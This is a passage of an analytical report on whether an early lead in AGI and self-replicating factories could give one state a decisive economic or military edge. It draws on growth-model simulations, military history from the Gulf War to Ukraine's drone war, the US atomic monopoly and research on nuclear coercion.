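At the start, copying reduces each gap by 0.05 a year. The loop adds back 0.025 a year when β and ρ are both 0.1, so the gaps shrink, and 0.075 when both are 0.3, so they grow. A smaller head start would not change whether the gaps shrink or grow, but with half the initial gaps, A would have about 6 times B's income after 20 years in the growing case, instead of 40 times.

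When hardware is scarce, the loop runs through investment. A's higher income pays for more data centres, which let it use more AI and learn more. The lead grows if βμ is greater than λx·(λh + μ), so a hardware shortage can protect the leader if the leader can afford to build data centres faster than the follower.

In Sytsma's equations, hardware constraints can affect both the tempo and the direction of the competition, although he writes that they affect only the tempo. In the scenario he calls a stable gap, the three λs are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware the lead would grow (0.08 against 0.0225), but with scarce hardware it slowly fades (0.01 against 0.015).

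### What 4,000 simulations found

Nobody knows the real values of β, ρ or λx for an economy with AGI, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing most values at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Capital adjusts quickly in half of the runs, so investment follows higher productivity almost at once, and slowly in the other half.

| Head start | Lead fades, fast capital | 100-fold income gap in 20 years, fast capital | Lead fades, slow capital | 100-fold income gap in 20 years, slow capital |
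|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

The lead fades in about a fifth of the runs however long the head start lasts, because its length doesn't affect whether copying is stronger than feedback. A longer head start creates a larger initial gap for feedback to widen, so more of the growing leads reach a 100-fold gap within 20 years. In the remaining runs, the lead grows but stays smaller than that, and after 20 years the leader is on average only about 30% richer than the follower.

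For the leader to go from equality to an economy 100 times the follower's in 20 years, it would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. If it then spent a tenth of its income on AI hardware, the follower would have to spend ten years of its total output to match one year of that spending.

It would also take time. Sytsma's own summary of the work, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about 10 years when technology reinforces itself and about 14.5 years when it does not. Some runs with self-reinforcing technology take only three years. A growing lead would give A far longer to use its advantage than the original head start would, but the gap would be well below 100-fold for most of that time.

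Self-reinforcing technology, meaning a positive λx, was present in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. It also made late resistance much less effective. Sytsma tested a package of measures that slow the leader's research and hardware construction, starting when the leader has five times the follower's income. The strongest version prevented a 100-fold gap in only 12% of the cases with self-reinforcing technology, compared with 93% of the cases without it, though there were only about 80 of the latter.

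That contrast depends partly on how strong he made the measures. The strongest package lowers λx by 0.06, so a run with a λx of 0.3 drops only to 0.24 and continues to diverge. Acting earlier helped somewhat, and the strongest package then prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps in runs with self-reinforcing technology.

### Why these are not probabilities

The table's percentages depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they don't mean that a two-year lead has a 62% chance of becoming overwhelming. The range for λx, −0.30 to 0.50, matters most. He made every value in it equally likely, so λx is positive in about 62.5% of the runs. With his other ranges, a positive λx always makes the lead grow, so his choice of ranges determined that about that share of runs would diverge.

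Roughly 78% of the runs with a positive λx reached a 100-fold gap, compared with only about 5% of those with a negative λx. The lead faded in more than half of the negative-λx runs. If the range for λx had been −0.30 to 0.10, with everything else unchanged, the lead would have faded in about 42% of all runs instead of about 21%.

Sytsma acknowledges that his case for the upper limit of 0.50 is rough. He starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in effectiveness every six months and supposes that automated research makes this four times faster. He then assumes that half of software progress counts toward the general quality of technology and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. The result is 0.53, which he rounds down.

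This calculation has another problem. It gives the difference between two growth rates, which would widen the logarithmic gap by the same amount every year, but a λx of 0.5 widens that gap in proportion to its size. The two rates are equal when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. At a 50-fold gap, the model makes the technology gap grow about four times as fast as the calculation justifies.

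The lower limit may be wrong too. At −0.30, copying takes 2.3 years to close half of a technology gap. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. That would imply a gap halving every six months, or a λx of about −1.4, far outside Sytsma's range. This comparison is rough, because test scores are a poor measure of an economy's technology and thirteen months is a short period. Sytsma also points out, in discussing the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, that efficiency gains that close a capability gap don't necessarily close gaps in deployment or data centres.

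The equations also keep every feedback equally strong for 20 years. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, leads that grow without limit in his model would level off at a large but finite size. His gaps are in income per person, so being larger, which could help B in the doubling formula, has no effect here. If B had three times A's population, a 100-fold gap in income per person would be a 33-fold gap in total income.

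Sytsma writes that a decisive economic advantage "is not a claim about coercive dominance". His model has no armies, alliances or third countries, and he assumes that the AI reliably does what its owners want. With 100 times B's income, A could pay for a much larger military, but the simulations can't show whether B would give in to it.

### Invention and adoption

In Sytsma's simulations, the leader never starts behind in anything. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that history often went differently. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which are useful in almost every industry. In his account, the country that gained most economically from such a technology was the one that spread it widely through its economy, even if others had invented it or dominated the most advanced industries.

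Ding's examples come from three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy by using machine tools across many industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. The United States stayed ahead, and Ding gives much of the credit to its wider use of computers.

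Sytsma's equations can produce the same outcome if B uses AI more widely and the other values are those with which A's lead grew to 40-fold. When A's technology is 28% better than B's but B is 49% ahead in deployment, B has three times A's income per person after 20 years. B learns more from its wider use than A learns from its better technology, so the feedback that would have favoured the inventor favours the adopter instead. A's head start in inventing self-replicating factories could therefore be worth little if B were quicker to build and use them.

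In Ding's cases, people had to learn to use each new technology, which is why he emphasizes training engineers so heavily. If AI could do the engineering and teach itself new tasks, adoption might take months instead of decades. The leader would then have less to fear from a rival with better technical schools, but it would still need factories, electricity and firms willing to change how they work.

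Ding and Allan Dafoe apply a similar argument to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023), with electricity as their main case. They argue that a general-purpose technology affects military strength broadly but late, and that much of its effect comes through a more productive civilian economy. They also argue that the technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong industrial base in it. On this view, A's new factories should strengthen its economy well before they transform its army, and B may use the delay to build factories of its own.

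## What has to be added to factories to make a usable military force?

If new technology strengthens an economy well before it strengthens an army, as Ding and Dafoe argue, State A could be rich but poorly armed for much of its lead. The table lists what A needs besides factories. The last column is inference, since no such factories exist yet.

| What A needs | What it does | Would self-replicating production shorten the wait? |
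|---|---|---|
| Weapons that work | Damage the targets A cares about | It speeds up manufacture but not design |
| Delivery and transport | Bring weapons within range | It can build ships, trucks and aircraft, but distance and enemy fire remain |
| Energy and munitions | Keep weapons moving and firing | Yes, if A has the raw materials, power plants and explosives works |
| Sensors | Find targets | It can build drones and satellites, but B can still hide things |
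| Communications | Carry orders and data under attack | It can replace lost equipment, but B can keep jamming |
| Testing | Finds faults before the enemy does | It allows more prototypes at once, but some faults take time to appear |
| Organisation | Trains, supplies and directs the force | Hardly at all, unless machines do this work too |

Small attack drones fly a few tens of kilometres at most. If an ocean lies between A and B, A has to ship its drones across and protect the ships and ports. Its factories could build the ships quickly, but the crossing would still take just as long.

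A weapon can also be new, plentiful and badly suited to its purpose. Germany's V-1 and V-2 missiles were a revolutionary advance in propulsion, but they caused significantly fewer civilian casualties in Britain than conventional bombing, according to US Air Force majors Adam Satterfield and Christopher Grimm in The Hill's *No, AI will not win the next war*. Some historians think the programme took resources that Germany needed for ordinary weapons.

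### What a delay costs

Suppose that A's factories can make either more factories or weapons, and that A wants as many weapons as possible by the end of a twelve-month lead. If factory capacity has a doubling time of *d*, A should build factories first and switch to weapons *d* / ln 2, or about 1.44 doubling times, before the deadline. If less time than that is available, A should make weapons from the start.

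The next table gives the size of the resulting arsenal, measured in months of output from A's original factories. In the right-hand column, A needs the last six months of its lead to ship the weapons and train units to use them.

| Doubling time | Arsenal with no delay | Arsenal with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 12 | 6 |
| Six months | 13 | 6 |
| Three months | 25 | 6 |
| One month | 2,170 | 34 |

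With a six-month delay, self-replication adds almost nothing to A's arsenal unless the doubling time is well under three months. Even with a doubling time of one month, A would have less than 2% of the weapons it could have had without the delay.

Only work that has to wait for the finished weapons has this large an effect. If factory capacity doubled every three months and there were no later delay, A would spend about the first seven and a half months expanding its factories. During that time, engineers could test designs on a few prototypes and officers could practise with simulators.

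### Money and organisational change

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) divides the obstacles to using a new military technology into financial and organisational ones, an account he calls adoption capacity theory. The financial obstacles depend on the technology's unit cost and on whether it has civilian uses that help to pay for it. The organisational obstacles depend on how far the technology disrupts what an armed force sees as its main task, or threatens the status of its elite, such as the fighter pilots in an air force.

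Horowitz's best-known example is the aircraft carrier. The British navy, the world's best at using battleships, invented the carrier in 1918 but thought of it mainly as a source of aircraft to spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships, and they used carriers as floating airfields that could strike on their own. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. He makes a similar point about Prussia. All of Europe had railways, rifles and telegraphs by the mid-nineteenth century, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to move forces quickly.

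Self-replicating manufacturing would remove much of the financial obstacle, first for A and then for B. High unit costs are one reason few countries have carriers, so cheap weapons would help B catch up once it had its own factories. The organisational obstacle would remain, and it may be worst for a country that already leads. Horowitz mentions the US military's decision not to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier without a pilot. He also acknowledges that arguments about military culture can become circular, because it is hard to tell whether an organisation can adopt something until it has tried.

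Armed forces now face this problem with AI. The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, reported in 2026 that Chinese open models trailed the best American systems by three to seven months, depending on the estimate. It called that lead effectively meaningless in military terms because armed forces take years to absorb AI. That goes too far, since the same article cites a US intelligence assessment from March 2026 that AI had already influenced targeting in recent conflicts. But most of the actual uses the article describes are in intelligence and planning, where people work in offices with good network connections.

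Getting AI into weapons at the front is harder. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon gives access to its models only through the cloud, so soldiers lose them when an enemy cuts the link. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the Army Cyber Institute writes that a model has to run on whatever hardware a ship or forward base can carry. The Pentagon has ordered its staff to integrate commercial models within 30 days of release, but Dotterrer reports that officers in the army's own AI training programme have worse promotion prospects than their peers, which more chips or robots would not change.

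The government may also have to obtain the technology from a company with views about its use. According to The Cipher Brief, talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, broke down after the company refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

### Why advanced weapons are hard to copy

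Scholars of international relations have generally assumed that a rising state can catch up cheaply by borrowing the leader's research. In *Why China has not Caught up yet*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2018) argue that weapons have become much harder to copy in this way because their complexity has grown exponentially since the second industrial revolution. They compare the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War with China's efforts to imitate American stealth fighters, and conclude that complexity now hinders imitators more than globalisation and better communications help them.

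Small defects matter a great deal in such machines. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis note that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. At the time, they judged that China was behind in stealth, jet engines and aerospace software. Much of the missing knowledge is tacit, meaning that engineers learn it from experience and can't fully explain it. In War on the Rocks, the Gillis cite a remark by former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors that knowledge is hard to steal if it can't be written down.

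A's lead lasts longer if B can't copy its best weapons quickly. But A faces the same complexity when it designs a new weapon, and a factory that doubles every month will produce faulty engines as quickly as good ones.

Self-replicating manufacturing could also weaken the protection that tacit knowledge gives. A factory that runs without skilled workers must have their know-how written into its software and design files, which B could steal. B would still need machines that could use the files, but it would no longer need to train a generation of engineers.

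Simpler weapons spread more easily, and states often buy what they can't copy. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), a critic objected that the Gillis say little about the arms trade. In a recent example, Ukraine issued its first export licence for finished combat drones in July 2026, for sale to the US Army, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026).

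### The Gulf War without Iraq's mistakes

Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological gap of twenty or thirty years can do. In less than six weeks, a US-led coalition of 795,000 troops destroyed an Iraqi army of hundreds of thousands, with only 240 coalition deaths. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that technology produced this result only in combination with Iraqi mistakes and American skill.

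He first argues against simpler explanations. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and the elite Republican Guard fought back, so bombing hadn't left the Iraqis without weapons. Better American tanks can't fully explain the low losses either, because US Marines in tanks from the 1960s also suffered few. At the army's training centre in California, American units with the newest tanks nearly always lost to a skilled practice enemy with simulated Soviet tanks.

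Biddle's most detailed evidence comes from the Battle of 73 Easting, in which three US cavalry troops destroyed a Republican Guard brigade and lost one vehicle to enemy fire. The Iraqis had put their tanks behind loose piles of sand, which revealed their positions and did not protect them. Their forward observers also failed to warn them, so many crews were outside their tanks when the attack began. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army rebuilt the battle in a computer simulation and changed one thing at a time.

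| Simulated battle | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| Both Iraqi mistakes, full US technology | 2 |
| Iraqis warned, but tanks still exposed | About 2 |
| Iraqi tanks dug in, but no warning | 5 |
| Both mistakes corrected | Almost 50 |
| Both mistakes, US tanks without thermal sights | 16 |
| Both mistakes, no thermal sights or US air supremacy | 40 |
| Both mistakes, full technology, US formation strung out | More than 25 |

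Almost 50 vehicles made up more than 70% of the American force. Thermal sights let US crews see through a sandstorm at long range, but the crews could not see a tank below ground level. If the Iraqis had dug in properly and stayed hidden until the Americans came close, most of the American advantage in range would have disappeared.

Biddle concludes that technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies without much changing wars between skilled ones. This is encouraging for B if it has a good army, but that army would have to be very good. In the simulations, the Iraqis still faced annihilation and destroyed no more than five American vehicles when only one of their mistakes was left uncorrected. The better A's technology, the fewer mistakes B can safely make, and few armies avoid mistakes along a whole front.

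The evidence comes from one battle in a flat desert, and Biddle acknowledges that a simulation isn't reality. The simulation varies the quality of American equipment but never the amount. The real attackers at 73 Easting were outnumbered, so the battle provides little evidence of what an army with ten times as many weapons could do to a well-prepared defender.

### Ten million drones a year

The war in Ukraine is a better test of quantity. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year, or about 27,000 a day, and aimed for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, told an interviewer that the country planned to make 8 to 9 million FPV (first-person-view) drones in 2026, which pilots usually steer into targets using an onboard camera.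 UA.News, which reported the interview, adds that Ukraine makes even more bomber and interceptor drones. That would put total production well above Zelensky's figure, so both numbers are best treated as rough claims by one side in a war.

Ukraine's defence ministry said in October that drone deliveries had reached almost 3.7 times their level in the same period of 2025, equivalent to doubling in a little over six months. The figure counts what the ministry's procurement agency bought, partly thanks to foreign support, although Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) calls it production. The doubling time falls within the four to eight months that Binder estimates for a reorganised economy of robot factories. A small industry with a simple product can grow that quickly without replicating itself, as long as it can draw workers, money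 and parts from elsewhere.

The front in Ukraine has barely moved. Russia gained just under 20 square kilometres in November 2026 and has averaged about 10.5 a month since May, compared with hundreds a month in 2024 and 2025. These figures come from AFP's analysis of data from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group (*Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November*, Arab News). On 1 November the ISW wrote that Russian forces had lost the initiative across the theatre as a whole (*Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses*, The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026).

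Russia also suffered heavy casualties for the territory it took. Ukraine's general staff counted 68,104 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded in November, the highest monthly figure of the war. That is about 3,400 for every square kilometre gained, according to Факти ICTV's *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* (2026), though the casualty count comes from Russia's enemy.

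Firsov gives drones much of the credit because they let Ukrainian commanders watch the whole line of contact and strike anyone who moves. That is plausible, but the territorial figures don't separate the effect of drones from that of artillery, mines, fortifications or Russian exhaustion. Russia also mass-produces drones, so the war doesn't show what would happen if only one side did.

Drones have done less to help Ukraine retake land. Zelensky says an operation in the Oleksandrivka area has recovered 875 square kilometres and 37 settlements since January, according to Infobae's *Rusia tuvo un avance mínimo en Ucrania durante noviembre y perdió terreno* (2026). That area is less than 1% of the land Russia still holds, which is about 19% of the country. Russia can also keep hurting Ukrainians in places its army can't reach by using long-range weapons, and *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment,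 December 3, 2026* (Bern, 2026) reports that it has intensified its strikes on Kyiv and other cities.

Each side keeps adapting to the other's equipment. Armies jam drone pilots' radio links, hang nets over roads and send interceptor drones after attacking ones. UA.News reports that Ukraine's defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, more than six a day. The figure covers equipment of every kind, so it measures the pace of countermeasures only indirectly. But it suggests that a factory able to change designs every few weeks may be worth more than one that makes a single design quickly.

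Soldiers have also adapted by spreading out and hiding, as armies have done since artillery and machine guns made it deadly to advance in a crowd. Firsov says that Russian assault groups once had dozens of people and now often have only a few. These small groups slip between Ukrainian positions and try to hold on until others arrive. Russian soldiers had earlier infiltrated about 36% of the land that Russia took in November.

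*Why New Tech Hasn't Revolutionized Warfare in Ukraine* (Biddle, 2023) described the changes in this war as evolutionary. According to the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies' summary of the longer version of his argument, both sides adapted in ways that greatly reduced the effect of new equipment, so the outcomes looked more like those of the world wars. Biddle wrote before Ukraine made drones by the million. The nearly static front of 2026 still fits his account, although moving in the open has become much more dangerous than he may have expected.

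### Superior intelligence against a prepared defence

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), another political scientist, Alex Weisiger, applies this reasoning to the first state to develop AGI. He expects that state to gain real military advantages, but smaller ones than many people assume.

AGI might make better decisions than human generals, but a sensible opponent avoids being predictable. Suppose A can attack by one of two roads and B has one strong reserve. If B chooses at random which road to defend and keeps the choice secret, A will run into the reserve half the time, however clever its planners are. A can do better only by finding out where the reserve is or by bringing enough force to attack along both roads. Weisiger's historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940. The plan was brilliant, but French and British generals could have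 cut off the attackers if they had recognised it sooner. AGI might have found the best plan available, but that plan could still have failed.

Even an army with a perfect plan has to get through the enemy's defences. An army that gathers in one place risks being destroyed by modern firepower, while defenders can spread out under cover, combine different kinds of weapons and give up ground to gain time. AGI might find the way through with the fewest losses, but Weisiger still expects those losses to be heavy. He also thinks a newly deployed military AGI would have blind spots, which a motivated enemy would look for.

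Weisiger takes speed more seriously. If machines act faster than people, they could overwhelm local defences with swarms of drones or watch the battlefield so closely that nothing could hide. He concedes that prepared defenders might then lose their current advantages. But he argues that the enemy would concentrate on countering whatever was hurting it most, as both sides have in Ukraine. No weapon would survive for long, so the side with AGI would have to replace its equipment constantly, and the rate of resupply would limit what it could do.

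Weisiger also expects well-supplied defenders to benefit from advanced AI. If B has good AI, even if it is less capable than A's, B's positions could become harder to attack than they are today. He thinks nuclear weapons would protect a nuclear-armed state's core interests whatever happened on the battlefield.

### If quantity and AI remove the delays

Self-replicating factories would do more to lift the limit on resupply than any other limit. Weisiger was writing about AGI in a world with ordinary factories. If A could replace its losses many times faster than B, then jamming, nets and interceptors might destroy most of A's drones and still fail to stop the rest.

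How much a larger force helps depends on whether all of it can fight at once. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed two simple models of attrition. In the first, every weapon can see and fire at the enemy, and a side's strength is the effectiveness of each weapon multiplied by the square of the number of weapons. An attacker with ten times as many weapons could beat a defender whose weapons were each up to 100 times as effective. In the second, the two sides can only fight a series of duels, so strength rises in proportion to numbers, and a tenfold advantage makes up for only a tenfold difference in effectiveness. Real battles follow neither model closely, but they move toward the second when forces dig in and spread out, and back toward the first when forces have good sensors.

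For decades, armed forces have moved toward fewer but better weapons. Horowitz suggests that AI could partly reverse this, because swarms of cheap machines working together might overwhelm a few expensive ships or aircraft. A would then need fewer of the complex weapons that the Gillis describe.

AI could also shorten the delays that more factories would not remove. If it designed weapons and ran most of the tests in simulation, A could have new models ready before its factories finished expanding, much as Drexler imagined with design-ahead. Training would change even more, because A could copy a skilled control program into a million drones in an afternoon, whereas every human drone pilot has to learn the job. A could then mass-produce the skill that Biddle found so important in the 1991 Gulf War. A new force of machines would also have no fighter pilots or battleship admirals to resist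 it, though A's leaders would still have to be willing to hand control to the machines.

Copying software onto a million drones also copies its faults. If B found a way to fool one drone, it could fool them all until A corrected the program. So the side that adapts faster has an advantage that may matter more than numbers. The stalemate in Ukraine depends on both armies learning at roughly similar speeds. If A could redesign its drones in a week and B needed two months to respond, B's countermeasures would nearly always target drones that A had stopped using.

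B would still have some protection. A can test its weapons in simulation only against defences it knows about, so some of B's countermeasures would surprise A. Ships would still need days or weeks to cross an ocean.

Removing delays also matters more the faster the factories double. If they doubled every year, cutting a six-month delay to nothing would only double the arsenal that A could field within a twelve-month lead. If they doubled every month, it would make the arsenal 64 times as large. AI that sped up design, training and command would therefore help most if a state's factories were already multiplying quickly. Binder estimates a doubling time of ten and a half months for present production methods. At that rate, A would do better to make weapons from the first day than to build more factories.

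## What did earlier technological leads win?

Nobody has yet had a lead in self-replicating manufacturing, so evidence on whether State A could turn weapons into concessions must come from other technologies. The closest modern case is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which lasted a little over four years, from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949.

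### Few bombs and fewer bombers

For most of that time the United States had very few bombs. Gartner's table *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, in *Historical Statistics of the United States*, gives higher numbers than the US government later declassified, but in both series most of the growth comes at the end.

| Year | Bombs, according to Gartner | Bombs, declassified US figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | 2 |
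| 1946 | 11 | 9 |
| 1947 | 32 | 13 |
| 1948 | 110 | 50 |
| 1949 | 235 | 170 |

On Gartner's figures, the US atomic stockpile doubled about every nine months, slightly faster than Binder's economy of robot factories running day and night. But it started so small that more than 85% of the 1949 total was added in the last two years. In April 1947 the United States probably had parts for seven bombs, but none was fully assembled. According to Norris, Cochran and Arkin, workers began building the first mass-produced bomb only in March 1949, five months before the first Soviet atomic test.

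Bombers were even scarcer. *April 11, 1950 -- Manzano Base, New Mexico*, an account of a later crash, notes that by June 1948 the air force had only 32 B-29s that could carry atomic bombs, all in a single unit. They needed bases much closer to the Soviet Union than America was, so an early war plan called Pincher relied on Britain. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* adds that the planners knew too little about the Soviet Union to analyse its targets in detail. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, in January 1949, not one crew completed the mission as planned.

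Secrecy made planning harder still. Senator Brien McMahon complained in a 1949 speech that only a few officials knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). Rocky Flats Facts' *America’s Plans for War Against the Soviet Union, 1945-1950* reports that the Atomic Energy Commission believed the law forbade it to tell military planners the number of bombs or their physical characteristics. Without knowing a bomb's size and weight, the planners could not work out how to carry it.

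The government was also slow to decide what it wanted. *Building a strategic air force* (Moody, 1995), an official air force history, dates the decision to create a strong atomic striking force to the end of 1947, when more than half of the lead had gone. Tight budgets slowed the work until the Korean War began in 1950, after the monopoly had ended.

### What planners thought the bombs could do

In May 1949 a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated what a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet urban areas over about 30 days would achieve. For its report, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, the committee had orders to assume that every bomb would reach its target, which was optimistic given the state of the bomber force.

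Even so, it expected Soviet industrial capacity to fall by only 30 to 40%, and not permanently. Up to 2.7 million people would die and another 4 million would be injured. Oil refining would suffer especially badly, so the Soviet army would run short of fuel. But before then, it could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East.

The committee did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. It thought the bombing would confirm Soviet propaganda for most people and make them more willing to fight. The Joint Chiefs called this an informed opinion about something nobody could firmly evaluate. They also thought such sudden damage would slow Soviet recovery considerably. The committee still recommended preparing to deliver as many bombs as possible, because nothing else could do serious damage so quickly. The services were fighting over budgets and the value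 of bombers at the time, but the committee had two members from each, so its report did not simply represent the air force's position.

### What the United States wanted and got

The most ambitious American demand was that an international authority own or control all dangerous atomic work. Bernard Baruch, the US representative, proposed this to the United Nations in June 1946. The authority would inspect every country, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once these controls were working. Soviet diplomats replied that everyone should ban and destroy the bombs first. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it.

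Baruch's proposal was a bargain rather than a threat, but its failure illustrates the problem of reassurance that Schelling described. Stalin would have had to stop his programme and admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more.

American leaders wanted Eastern Europe to have the free elections that Stalin had promised at Yalta in February 1945. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the atomic bomb would strengthen his position when the foreign ministers met in London that September, but his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb and conceded nothing of substance. By the end of 1948, communists governed Poland, Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. The Soviet army had occupied most of the region during the war. The United States had cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.6 million by mid-1947 and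 had no army in Europe that could have driven the Soviets out.

The atomic bomb was more useful to the United States in Berlin. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut off the roads, railways and canals to the western half of the city. Truman sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, though none of them could carry atomic bombs. The United States and Britain then supplied West Berlin by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. Fear of the bomb may have helped to discourage Soviet forces from shooting at the transport planes, which would count as deterrence. But the blockade lasted eleven months despite the bomb, and the success of the airlift gave Stalin a good reason to end it.

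American pressure got results on two smaller matters in 1946. Yugoslavia released captured American airmen after a 48-hour ultimatum, and Soviet troops left northern Iran. Truman later claimed he had sent Stalin an ultimatum over Iran, but historians have found no record of one. Iran had also promised the Soviets an oil concession.

### Why nobody started a preventive war

Some people wanted to use the lead before it ran out. General Leslie Groves, who had run the atomic bomb project, wrote soon after the war that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of them.

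Truman's government overestimated how long its nuclear monopoly would last, so it had little reason to hurry. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb. As late as July 1949, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date. Soviet scientists, with help from spies, tested one less than two months later.

Officials set out the military and political objections to preventive war most clearly in NSC-68, a policy paper written for Truman in April 1950, after the American atomic monopoly had ended. They expected that atomic attacks alone would not make the Soviet government surrender and that its army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. They thought many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. They also doubted that winning such a war would settle the contest with communism, because the United States would still have to create a political order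 that the defeated would accept. In September 1950, Truman told the public that the United States did not believe in preventive war.

His moral objection was real, but it also happened to match the military advice. His government would have been more tempted if it had had several thousand bombs and enough aircraft to deliver them.

### The record of nuclear threats

The political scientists Sechser and Fuhrmann concluded in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) that nuclear weapons don't usually help a state make others comply. They give more of their evidence in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book.

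The dataset covers 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force, either in words or by moving troops. It excludes demands between states already at war. Some threats came from several states, so the dataset contains 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of those pairs. A threat counts as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

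| Who made the threat | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| A state with nuclear weapons | 20% |
| A state without nuclear weapons | 32% |
| A nuclear state, against a target without nuclear weapons | 16% |
| All challengers without such a monopoly | 33% |

Nuclear weapons probably don't make threats less effective. When Sechser and Fuhrmann accounted for conventional strength, the issues at stake and other factors, the predicted success rate of threats was 29% with nuclear weapons and 41% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The size of the arsenal made no difference either. They also found no nuclear advantage when they counted threats as successful even if the challenger had used a little force or the target had met only some of the demands.

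They attribute this to the limits of nuclear weapons, which are poor tools for taking a city or rescuing hostages. Using one to punish a country that can't retaliate in kind would bring sanctions and isolation, and might drive other countries to get nuclear weapons too. A challenger is rarely fighting for its survival, so the target doubts that it would accept those consequences. In 1968 North Korea refused to release the captured USS *Pueblo*, although it had little to lose by giving up the ship. Argentina refused to leave the Falkland Islands in 1982 despite Britain's nuclear weapons.

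Averages of this kind can mislead, because states choose what to demand. If a strong state demands a whole province and a weak one demands a border village, and each succeeds half the time, their success rates are equal but the strong state has won far more. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that 51% of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72% of other states' demands. This partly eases the concern, though it doesn't measure how much territory each side wanted. A reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* raised another difficulty, that ambitious or endangered states are the most likely to build nuclear weapons.

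The data also have little bearing on the years when only the United States had the bomb. The list of failed threats by nuclear states includes no American threat before 1964, so during its monopoly the United States either made no threats of this kind or succeeded with those it made.

Matthew Kroenig reached a different conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, published in the same journal issue as Sechser and Fuhrmann's article. He studied 52 pairings of opposing nuclear-armed states across 20 crises and found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win. He argues that a state expecting to suffer less in a nuclear war will run greater risks, so its opponent backs down first.

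Both findings can be true because they concern different questions. Kroenig compared nuclear states with one another, while most of the challengers and targets in Sechser and Fuhrmann's study had no nuclear weapons. Kroenig also counted victories in crises whether or not anyone had made a threat. The database he used includes the 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo, in which American planes carried Belgian paratroopers and the Soviet Union objected. It records a win for the United States and a loss for the Soviet Union, although neither had demanded anything of the other. About 85% of the crises in the database involve no coercive threat.

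Sechser and Fuhrmann's comparison would be more relevant if only A had advanced weapons, while Kroenig's would be more relevant once B had some too.

Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, object that both sides count many cases in which nuclear weapons played no part. They looked for demands backed by an actual threat of nuclear use and found only ten since 1945. Three plausibly worked: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the threat made during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969.

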